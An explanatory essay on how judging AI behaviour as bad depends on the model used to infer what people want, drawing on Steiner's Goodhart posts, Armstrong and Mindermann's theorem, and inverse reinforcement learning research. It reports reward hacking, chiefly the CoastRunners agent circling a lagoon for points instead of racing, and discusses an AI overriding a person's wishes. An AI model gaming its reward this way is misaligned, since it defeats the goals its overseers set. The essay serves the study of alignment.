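# Whether the badness of an AI behaviour depends on the world model used to judge it

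## What does it mean to say that a judgement of badness depends on a model of the world?

When researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, call a system's behaviour bad, they usually mean that it goes against what people want or value. Nobody can observe wants directly, so they have to be inferred from what people do and say. That inference requires a model of the people, their surroundings and the choices open to them. A different model may lead to different inferred wants, and so to a different judgement of the AI's behaviour. *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), a series of five posts by Charlie Steiner on the AI Alignment Forum, explores the consequences of this, and one of its main examples doesn't involve AI.

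Trainers at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi kept the pools clean by giving dolphins fish in exchange for litter. Carl Safina's *Beyond Words* (2015), in a passage printed in The Sun Magazine, describes how one dolphin, Kelly, realised that a small piece of paper earned the same fish as a big sheet. She began hiding paper under a weight at the bottom of the pool and tearing off one piece at a time to trade when a trainer passed. In California, a dolphin named Spock did much the same with a paper bag he had stuffed behind an underwater pipe.

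Most people who hear the story conclude at once that the trainers did not get what they wanted, and don't notice that they have assumed anything. But that conclusion depends on a small model, and Steiner spells out its variables: how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering trash, and whether they got a fish. These variables make it easy to state that the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. Tearing up the trash is then plainly a failure, since deliveries go up and the pool gets no cleaner. The same events can also be described without these variables. A list of the positions of every molecule in the pool, for example, has no entry for "clean". A very literal observer who looked only at what the trainers rewarded might conclude that they wanted as many separate bits of trash as possible, and that Kelly served them very well.

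Nobody believes the literal observer, because the clean-pool model predicts far more of what the trainers do when they are not handing out fish. (Safina, incidentally, doesn't tell the story as a failure. He puts it among examples of "insight, innovation, planning, culture". His question is about the dolphin's mind, and for that question the state of the pool hardly matters.)

### Rewards, policies and proxies

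A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. Under the trainers' reward function, Kelly got one fish per piece, whatever its size. A policy is what an agent does in each situation, so Kelly's policy was roughly "hide paper, wait for a trainer, tear, trade". A world model is a representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. A person, an AI or an outside judge can hold one. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by adjusting its policy until it collects more reward.

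Goodhart's law describes what went wrong in the pool. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, states that a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation. Its example is a Soviet factory that officials graded on the number of shoes it made, and which turned to making many tiny shoes. A proxy covers at best part of the real goal, but an optimiser works on everything the proxy measures, including the parts nobody cared about. The number of pieces of litter was a decent measure of cleaning as long as the dolphins brought the litter in whole.

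Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from behaviour back to a reward function. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates the task as finding $r_\theta(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, from an expert's demonstrations, where $\theta$ stands for the reward function's adjustable parameters. It classes the problem as ill-posed because many values of $\theta$ can yield the same observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, on which the survey draws, gives as one reason for attempting it that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. Kelly's behaviour illustrates this. When a gull flew into her pool, she caught it, and the trainers gave her several fish for it. After that she saved a fish from her meals and used it to bait more gulls. This is unsurprising if Kelly wants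 fish, but a list of her moves with paper would not have predicted it.

### Where the thesis comes from, and its three claims

Steiner set out to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but became convinced that this framing was leading him to talk nonsense. In the usual version of the law, optimising a proxy, $U$, hard enough makes it diverge from a person's true values, $V$. This works for dolphin trainers, but Steiner could not find the $V$ for a whole human being and an AI that might rearrange a great deal of the world on her behalf. He argued that humans are physical systems and do not contain a utility function, a single rule that scores every possible state of the world. In reply to a reader, he said the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard for judging the results.

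The opening post appeared on 26 August 2021, according to the listing on LessWrong. *Competent Preferences*, *Goodhart Ethology* and *Models Modeling Models* followed between 2 September and 2 November, and *Goodhart: Endgame* closed the series. In August 2022 Steiner announced a thorough rewrite of the series. In the discussion under the last post, he credited several of its main ideas, including that human preferences are under-defined, to the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong. He thought the biggest difference between their approaches was that he avoided the word "utility".

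The thesis bundles together three claims, and it is possible to accept one without the others.

One claim is that the values one infers depend on the model as well as on the data. In symbols,

$$\hat{R} = I(D, M),$$

where $D$ is the data on what people did and said, $M$ the model of them and their surroundings, $I$ the procedure of inference and $\hat{R}$ the reward function that comes out. Hold $M$ fixed and the data settle the answer. Talk of "learning what people want" mostly does hold it fixed, without mentioning it. An early version of Steiner's opening post listed what has to go into the choice: what state the environment is in, which physical system to infer preferences from, how to make the inference, how to resolve inconsistencies, and how to extrapolate to new contexts. Even the trainers raise some of these. Is the relevant system the person on shift, or the institute? Would they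 still want a spotless pool if it took enough chlorine to hurt the dolphins?

Another claim, about language, is that context determines which model the word "bad" relies on. A trainer who calls Kelly's habit bad is talking about litter. A vet at the same pool who called the gull-baiting bad would probably be thinking of injuries and infections, not litter. Neither would need to explain this. Someone could agree and still think that every such model is a fragment of one complete and true account of what people want.

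The remaining claim is that nobody needs such an account in order to choose. Steiner grants that one has to settle on something in practice, but he denies that this must involve finding out which model is the True one. If a trainer isn't sure whether there is paper behind the pipe, she can send a diver to find the answer, and probabilities are the right tool for handling her ignorance until the diver comes back. No such check can settle whether a passing craving should count among a person's values. This claim is the most contestable part of the thesis, and it doesn't follow from the claim about inference, because inferred values could vary with the model even if one model were right and the others wrong.

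### Factual and interpretive dependence

It matters how a verdict depends on a model. The dependence is factual when the verdict changes because two models predict different observable events. The trainers expected that giving the dolphins a fish for each piece of litter would mean less litter. A colleague who knew dolphins better might have predicted that they would tear the litter into smaller pieces to earn more fish. They would disagree about whether the scheme was good, and watching the pool for a week would settle the disagreement.

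Dependence is interpretive when the verdict changes even though the two models give the same probability to every observable event, so no amount of observation could resolve the difference. Let $P_M(e \mid a)$ be the probability that model $M$ gives to an observable event $e$ if someone takes action $a$. Dependence is factual when $P_{M_1}(e \mid a)$ and $P_{M_2}(e \mid a)$ differ for some $e$ and $a$, and this difference changes the verdict. It is interpretive when the two probabilities are equal for every $e$ and $a$, but the reward functions inferred through $M_1$ and $M_2$ rank the same behaviour differently.

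Steiner illustrates the interpretive kind with a reluctant addict, who can be said to want heroin or not to want it without disputing any of the raw data. Suppose that she buys heroin most days, tells her friends that she hates it, throws her supply away on Sunday and goes back to the dealer on Monday. On one model, she wants the drug and throws it away out of passing guilt. On another, she wants to be free of it but goes back out of a compulsion she can't resist. Suppose also that both models predict the same purchases, complaints and relapses. If she asks an AI assistant for help and it finds her a cheaper dealer, it does her a favour on the first model and harms her on the second.

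According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compatibilism*, a 2019 course handout on a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt, the sentence "A wants to X" conveys little without context. It can be true even if A also wants to refrain from X, does not "really" want to do X, or would even prefer to die. Frankfurt addressed this by separating first-order desires, which are for actions, from second-order desires, which are for desires. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and she wants the desire not to take it to be the one that moves her.

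We could replace the rival models with one fuller description, in which she wants heroin at one level and rejects it at another. This clears up some of the confusion, but the assistant still has to serve one level or the other, and the description doesn't settle which. Frankfurt's view gives a reason to side with the desire that she herself wants to win. Another observer might see that second-order desire as just one more thing going on in her head, perhaps a wish to look respectable, with no special authority over the rest. The two observers could disagree about this and still agree on everything she will ever do.

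A real case that comes close is Gruber and Köszegi's comparison of two models of American smokers in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 "rational addiction" model, smokers foresee all the consequences of addiction and smoke because the pleasure is worth it to them. Gruber and Köszegi's alternative keeps the foresight but makes preferences inconsistent over time, so a smoker may sincerely plan to quit next month but no longer want to when the time comes. To test for foresight, they examined whether smoking changed after a state enacted a cigarette tax rise but before the rise took effect. They used monthly figures from birth records, which since 1989 have noted whether the mother smokes and how much. Smoking fell before the price went up. This rules out smokers who ignore the future, but both models predict the fall in such similar ways that Gruber and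 Köszegi could not tell them apart with their data.

The two models still lead to very different advice for governments. If smokers are rational addicts, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If their preferences are inconsistent, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack at standard values of a life, about a hundred times the harm to others. In their simulations, even modest inconsistency raised the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. So a tax that unjustifiably burdens smokers under the first model benefits them under the second.

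This is not quite a pure case of interpretive dependence, because a richer dataset might separate the models, and to that extent the dispute is factual. The economists cite evidence from outside their dataset, such as smokers who fail to carry out their stated wish to quit and who look for devices to control themselves, and they take it to favour inconsistent preferences. A pure case would need two models that match on every dataset anyone could collect, and whether such pairs exist is more a mathematical question than an empirical one.

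### A verdict that hardly moves

People who hold different models of the world need not disagree about whether a behaviour is bad. The best-known example in AI comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent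 higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the episode in terms of reward and policy. The points were a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and they changed which policy was optimal, so that going in circles was the best thing to do under the agent's reward function. A known safeguard is to make shaping rewards "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent is rewarded only for net progress on some measure. The agent would then gain nothing from a full circle back to the starting point, whereas CoastRunners gave it points for every lap.

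Judging the boat's circling to be bad requires a model of the world, one that includes "race", "finish" and some notion of what OpenAI's researchers were after. But the circling is bad under any reasonable model, whether one models the researchers, an ordinary player, or a spectator who knows only that this is a race. A perverse model could avoid that verdict by assuming that the researchers wanted points all along, since they wrote points into the reward. Steiner grants that programming an AI to drive a boat into walls is some evidence against wanting it to win. The more accurate model is still one in which the researchers wanted a win and made a mistake.

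The mistake was about what would happen once training started, so any earlier disagreement about using the score would have been factual, and watching the boat resolved it. Steiner thinks that in most of the familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people are likewise wrong about what a system will do. If he is right, those examples are weak evidence for interpretive dependence. Using the score as the reward causes no trouble in the Atari game Breakout, which is too small to contain a perverse way of winning. The bricks at the back are worth more, so a trained agent tends to hit them first even where a human would rather finish the round sooner, but hardly anyone would call that bad.

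### What the thesis leaves standing

Steiner holds that some models of a person are better than others. A model could describe a person in such fine physical detail that every twitch counts as intended. On that model, she wanted whatever she did, or she wants to obey the laws of physics. Steiner calls such positions unpalatable, and they would make it impossible for an AI to go against anyone's wishes. He asks that a model treat people as agents with human limitations, and that it include only preferences that predict behaviour well enough to justify the complexity they add, which he calls "competent preferences". He also asks that the model fit people's own opinions about how others should interpret them.

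That last requirement is circular, since it uses people's preferences to pick the model from which to infer their preferences. *Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges and accepts this circularity. Steiner agrees that people value things in the ordinary sense of the word, but denies that there is a single utility function behind this, any deviation from which is bad. An AI could then do well if its behaviour fits anywhere within a fuzzy range of values that observers might reasonably attribute to people, and a boat burning in a lagoon is outside that range. This depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. Steiner acknowledges that he needs a definition of which models count as treating a person as an agent at all, and he describes the one he has as "somewhat magical", meaning that he thinks it should be possible to supply but does not know how.

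## Can the same behaviour support opposite accounts of what a person wants?

A richer dataset might have separated the two models of American smokers, but for some pairs of accounts no dataset could, even though one account is the exact reverse of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an observer who knows the person's surroundings and what she would do in every situation, including those that never come up. We can also assume that all the person's beliefs are correct, since false beliefs would only add to the difficulty.

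### A planner and a reward function

A father loses at draughts to his six-year-old. He may want to win but be bad at the game, or he may be a good player who is losing on purpose. Both explanations fit the same moves, so nobody can infer what he wants from the moves without also assuming something about how well he plays.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the person's policy, $\pi$, as the output of a planner, $p$, applied to a reward function, $R$. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the planner stands for whatever lies between wanting and doing: skill, forgetfulness, bias, weakness of will. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if

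$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner returns $\pi$ when given $R$. The proof uses a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so $p(R) = \pi$.

So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Asking the person doesn't help, because her answer is one more action in one more situation, and $\pi$ already includes it. Watching her for longer doesn't help either, since the observer already knows all of $\pi$. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing $\pi$ if she wants $R$ is

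$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be never follows from what is without some extra assumption.

### Three readings that fit anyone

A planner need not be as absurd as the one in the proof to cause trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, and at least one of them looks reasonable. The first pair combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. On this account she is perfectly rational and always does what she wants. The second pair negates both parts, so the planner takes the action with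 the lowest immediate reward and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She is then perfectly anti-rational and always does what she least wants. The third pair gives every action a reward of 0 and uses the planner from the proof, so she is indifferent to everything and her behaviour reflects no preference.

In one example, a woman smokes every evening, and an AI assistant hides her cigarettes so that she goes without. The table scores the AI's act by how much it changes her reward for the evening. It adds a more ordinary reading, in which she wants to quit but is weak-willed. It also adds a second act for comparison, in which the AI hides the dinner she eats every evening.

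| Reading | How she chooses | Reward for smoking | Reward for going without | AI hides cigarettes | AI hides dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Indifferent | Smokes and eats regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to quit but is weak-willed | Takes the best option unless she has a craving | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

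All four readings predict the same evenings, and the AI's act comes out as harmful, helpful or neither. This is interpretive dependence in its pure form. The weak-willed reading happens to agree with the anti-rational one about the cigarettes, and it takes the dinner to separate them. (The scores leave out any objection she has to an assistant that hides her things. One could add it to the reward function, and the same trouble would start again with that.)

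Whether an AI has manipulated someone also depends on the choice of reading. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can leave a person alone or intervene in a way that changes her later behaviour. In one pair of planner and reward function that fits, she is rational throughout, and her reward function favours her old behaviour if the AI leaves her alone and her new behaviour if it intervenes, so the AI has done nothing against her wishes. In another, she keeps her original reward function but her planner stops responding to it after the intervention, so the AI has overridden her wishes. Both pairs predict everything she does before and after the intervention.

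### How much an AI could lose by guessing

An AI that can't tell which reward function is right might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how well this can work for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to people whose planner is unknown.

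The regret of a policy under a reward function is the best total reward available minus the total that the policy collects. Write $V_R(\sigma)$ for the total that the AI's policy $\sigma$ collects under $R$. Choose the $R$ for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and set beside it its mirror image, $-R$. Whatever the AI gains under one it loses under the other, so its own total cancels when the two regrets are added:

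$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \text{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy could have. The two regrets that add up to it can't both be less than half of it. The person's behaviour is consistent with both $R$ and $-R$, so whatever the AI does, its regret under one of them is at least half of the worst possible regret.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a related theorem with a small example. An agent can move between two states but doesn't know which one is valuable. The best it can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is valuable. Similarly, the assistant in the table could hide the cigarettes every other evening, and it would be wrong half the time whichever of the opposed readings is correct.

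This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how likely the worst case is. If we were justified in assigning the mirror-image reward function a probability of one in a million, nobody would need to alternate. Such a low probability would need a justification, and scientists usually appeal to simplicity.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Any pair that fits the person already contains her whole policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function and read the policy off. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

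$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1,$$

where $c_1$ is the length of the short program that does the running. In the other direction, a degenerate pair is easy to make out of the policy. A program for $R_\pi$ only has to look up what the person does and return 1 if the action matches, and a greedy planner is a short loop. Hence

$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c_2,$$

with $p_g$ for the greedy planner. Put together, the perfectly rational pair is at most $c_1 + c_2$ longer than the simplest pair there is, and much the same holds for the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. As for the sensible account of a person, whatever it is, its mirror image costs only two extra minus signs.

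The sensible account of the smoker also has to include everything she does, plus a division of her behaviour into wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this division takes a lot of information. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A full account has to specify how strong this bias is for a given person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also cannot calculate the division from the policy, because it depends partly on who is judging. They cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways.

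They label this last part a conjecture. If it is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate readings. If it is false, the degenerate and sensible accounts are about equally simple, so simplicity still gives no reason to pick the sensible one.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as before. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated reward functions, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but allows a hybrid that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

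Armstrong and Mindermann concede one real gap in the theorem, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is false in a language that encodes the sensible account as the single character "0" and makes every other account enormously long. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which flipping a sign or finding a maximum takes little code, and note that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. The gap doesn't seem to help much, though, because anyone who designs a language to make the sensible account of the smoker the shortest must already know which account that is.

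### A milder ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning has an older ambiguity that does less damage. It remains even if the observer knows the planner and the planner is rational. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its "potential", and change the reward function to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might follow, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Along any path, the potential of each state comes in once with a minus sign, on arrival, and once with a plus sign, on departure. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, and that is the same for every policy. So the ranking of policies doesn't change, which is why potential-based shaping would have been safe in the boat race.

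Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, considers a person who chooses better actions more often but not always. Kang proves that two reward functions lead this person to the same policy if they differ by a shaping term, and reports from earlier work that they do so only if they differ in this way. An AI that acts for the person in the surroundings where it watched her can therefore use either of two such functions and do equally well.

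Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can recommend different actions when the surroundings change. Suppose a hall has a left door to the kitchen and a right door to the garden. Every morning a man goes left, has breakfast and leaves for work. In one reward function, being in the kitchen is worth 1 and going through either door is worth nothing. Potential-based shaping can move that reward to the left door, so that going through it is worth 1 and being in the kitchen is worth nothing. Both functions give the left-hand route a total of 1. Then a builder swaps the two rooms. An AI helper using the original function sends the man through the right door to his breakfast. One using the shaped function sends him left into the garden, because the shaping term was based on where each door used to lead and no longer cancels.

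Economists often deal with this by assigning one action in each state a value of zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. In the altered house, though, assigning zero to leaving the kitchen selects the wrong reward function. Another approach is to assume that rewards depend on places and not on actions, which selects the breakfast explanation. Kang shows that a well-known method of this kind, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, recovers the right reward only under further conditions, including that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

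Watching the man in enough differently arranged houses would, at least in principle, make it clear that he wants breakfast. No amount of observation would settle what the smoker wants, because we can always choose a planner that makes each reading fit whatever she does.

### What people add to the evidence

People judge one another's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer what a person wants.

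A few shared assumptions may be enough to rule out the degenerate readings, which nobody defends. Assuming that people want something rules out the indifferent reading, and assuming that they seldom seek out the worst option available rules out the anti-rational one. People seem to agree less on assumptions that would help decide between the contented smoker and the weak-willed one. Many would accept that a wish someone repeats in calm moments counts for more than what she does during a craving, but not everyone would. Armstrong and Mindermann report that people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

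The process that produces a behaviour can also be evidence of what a person wants. In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confident play as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but she calls either way. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the code provides information beyond the policy. But this method works only if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables to read.

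### Learning the biases from data

If wrong assumptions about the planner did little harm, one could pick a rough one and move on. Most methods do pick one, usually Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } a).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her choices approach perfection. But rough assumptions about how she chooses can badly distort what we infer she wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several results on this, including a 2022 proof that a wrong planner (the assumed model of how a person turns wants into actions) almost always yields a wrong reward function. A 2023 paper showed that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the planner can produce almost arbitrarily large errors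 in the inferred reward.

However, a bias can help an observer infer what a person wants, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies between a person and two prizes. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize is bigger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the bigger prize, which shows her preference.

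So it would be valuable to learn people's biases from data instead of guessing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted. Assuming only that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks is not enough, because an agent that maximises a reward function and one that minimises its negative behave identically in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks. Learning how the agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong planner, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy they lost by using a neural network as the planner instead of an exact calculation.

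Schwarzer and colleagues removed that bottleneck by training a network to go straight from behaviour to reward, without a planner, using many examples of behaviour whose true reward they knew. On the grid benchmark from 2019, this came close to the maximum score for every kind of biased agent. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object. The only demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward closed about 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, against 90 percent for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In an easier reaching task, some demonstrators headed for the wrong point, in the extreme case the mirror image of the right one, which is close to what an anti-rational agent would do. The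 method still worked as long as the error was consistent enough to undo.

It coped because the training data included the rewards, which programmers had written into the simulators. Applying the method to the smoker would require a large set of smokers labelled with what each of them really wants, which is what is in dispute. The method would still need a normative assumption, but about the labels rather than the planner. Schwarzer and colleagues list estimating rewards from annotations or stated preferences as an open problem. Their guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

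Two papers from 2026 make similar trades. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) infers one reward function from two batches of demonstrations, some given freely and some given after the robot has drawn the person's attention to a feature she had neglected, and assigns each batch its own level of rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. It adjusts the rationality parameter $\beta$ for each response, because discounting every answer to a question that invites bias would also discount the answers of people who avoided the bias. Both methods need some prior view about which feedback to trust more. For the neglected feature that view is very plausible, but it doesn't come from the demonstrations.

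*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how what an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on what the observer assumes about her choices. The paper considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different genres of film. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which choice is best by copying her last one, but provably can't learn how much better it is than the others. For example, if she has settled on thrillers, her choices don't reveal whether comedies came a close second. If the observer instead assumes that her choices approach Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, how often she picks each option also reveals how much better some options are than others.

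Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people's biases can't be learned without some limit on the kinds of error people make. Drawing on the theory of resource rationality, they suggest limiting these to the errors expected of a mind that makes sensible use of limited time and computing power. Such a mind takes shortcuts but has no reason to work hard at getting the worst outcome, which rules out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good design for some ancestral environment assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are not. That objection is weaker if one uses the theory only to restrict the planner and leaves the reward function open.

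### Scoring preferences by prediction

Steiner's competent preferences don't require anyone to find the true decomposition. He suggests scoring a model of a person by the bits of prediction it gains minus the bits of complexity it costs. One way to write this is

$$\text{score}(M) = \log_2 \frac{P_M(D)}{P_0(D)} - K(M),$$

where $D$ is what the person did and $P_0$ is a baseline that knows nothing about her, such as a coin toss for every choice.

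Suppose that over twenty weeks the smoker smokes on 95 of 100 weekday evenings and throws the rest of the packet away on 18 of 20 Sundays. A model that assigns a 95 percent chance to smoking each weekday evening gains about 71 bits over the coin-flip model. A model that also assigns a 90 percent chance to throwing the packet away each Sunday gains about 11 more. The complexity figures in the table are invented.

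| Model | Bits of prediction gained | Bits of complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to smoke | 71 | 20 | 51 |
| She wants to quit but gives in to cravings | 82 | 26 | 56 |
| She smokes on weekday evenings and clears out on Sundays | 82 | 15 | 67 |

The wish to quit gives the better account here because it explains the Sundays and adds six bits to the description. If it added fifteen, the account would score 47 and lose to the plain wish to smoke. The number of bits depends on how briefly the model's language can express "craving", so Armstrong and Mindermann's concession about programming languages applies here too.

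The highest score goes to a timetable that attributes no wants to her. This is why Steiner compares only "agent-shaped" models, which treat the person as having preferences and acting on them. But it is easy to turn the timetable into such a model by saying that she wants to smoke on weekday evenings, wants to clear out the packet on Sundays, and always does what she wants. This is the perfectly rational reading again, and it still scores highest despite needing perhaps three extra bits. The anti-rational version is only slightly longer.

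Steiner tries to exclude such models by requiring that a model allow for human limits. This requirement relies on common sense about which actions were really open to the person. He points out that some physically possible action of his would cure cancer, but that not taking it doesn't mean he prefers cancer to exist. He defines neither this common sense nor the boundary of "agent-shaped". Until someone does, people can use the score to compare candidates they already find reasonable, but not to explain what makes those candidates reasonable.

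The score isn't meant to measure importance either. Someone may care deeply about a value she is still unclear on, and be quite predictable about something trivial. Because a competent preference only has to cover a small part of a person's life, one person can have several that conflict. The smoker may competently want to smoke and competently want to quit, so an AI that hides her cigarettes violates one preference and serves the other. To decide between them, Steiner would turn to the smoker's meta-preferences, including her views on which of her own habits count as addiction. By contrast, nearly any model that predicts her well represents her as wanting her dinner, with no conflicting preference, and an AI that hid it would be doing something bad under all of those models.

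## How do a person's beliefs about the world change what their choices and ratings reveal?

The readings of the smoker differed in how her wants turn into actions, but none involved a mistaken belief about the world. People often have mistaken beliefs, which can lead an observer to infer desires they don't have.

Take a woman who leaves home with an umbrella. Carrying it costs her 1, in whatever units measure her convenience, and getting wet would cost her $L$. If she puts the probability of rain at $p$ and chooses sensibly, she takes the umbrella when

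$$pL > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad L > 1/p.$$

If a person thinks rain is 50 percent likely and takes an umbrella, her choice implies that she considers getting wet more than twice as bad as carrying the umbrella. If she thinks rain is 10 percent likely, the same choice implies that she considers it more than 10 times as bad. So even an observer who is certain that she is rational learns only about the product of how likely she thinks rain is and how bad she considers getting wet.

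This matters when an AI acts for her. Suppose she is only just willing to carry the umbrella, so $pL$ is 1. One day she forgets it, it is raining, and her AI assistant can order a taxi that costs her 5. If she used to carry the umbrella because she thought rain was 50 percent likely, getting wet is a loss of 2 to her, and the taxi leaves her 3 worse off. If she thought rain was 10 percent likely, getting wet is a loss of 10, and the taxi leaves her 5 better off.

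The assistant could ask her how likely she thought rain was, or offer her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If she would pay up to 50p for the ticket, that would suggest she thinks rain is 50 percent likely. But this inference holds only if a pound is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If she thinks rain is 10 percent likely, but a pound is worth nine times as much to her when it rains, she will also pay up to 50p. An observer can therefore use bets to separate her beliefs from her desires only by assuming something about the desires.

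### Fixing one side to find the other

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, puts the problem in general form. Suppose that a person picks better actions more often, in the Boltzmann way. How often she picks each action then reveals the differences between the actions' total values, where the total value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

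$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $r$ and $\gamma$ are her reward and discount, as before, $p$ is her belief about which state $s'$ will follow, and $V$ is the value she expects from that state onwards. Her choices give information only about $Q$, and an observer who changes the assumed beliefs can usually keep $Q$ the same by changing the assumed rewards.

Different combinations of rewards and beliefs can lead a person to make the same choices. With two states and two actions, her policy consists of two numbers, the probability that she takes the first action in each state. Those probabilities depend on nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to a given state, and a discount factor. Observing more of her choices would let us estimate the two probabilities more precisely, but two numbers would still be too few to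 determine all nine unknowns.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events, which researchers can estimate from data. If researchers also know how much the person discounts future rewards and the reward of one action in each state, only one set of remaining rewards fits the choices. But they will then mistake any error in the person's beliefs for a feature of her desires. If it rains on one day in ten and the woman thinks it rains on one in two, they will put the harm of getting wet at 10 when it is really 2, so her assistant will order the taxi.

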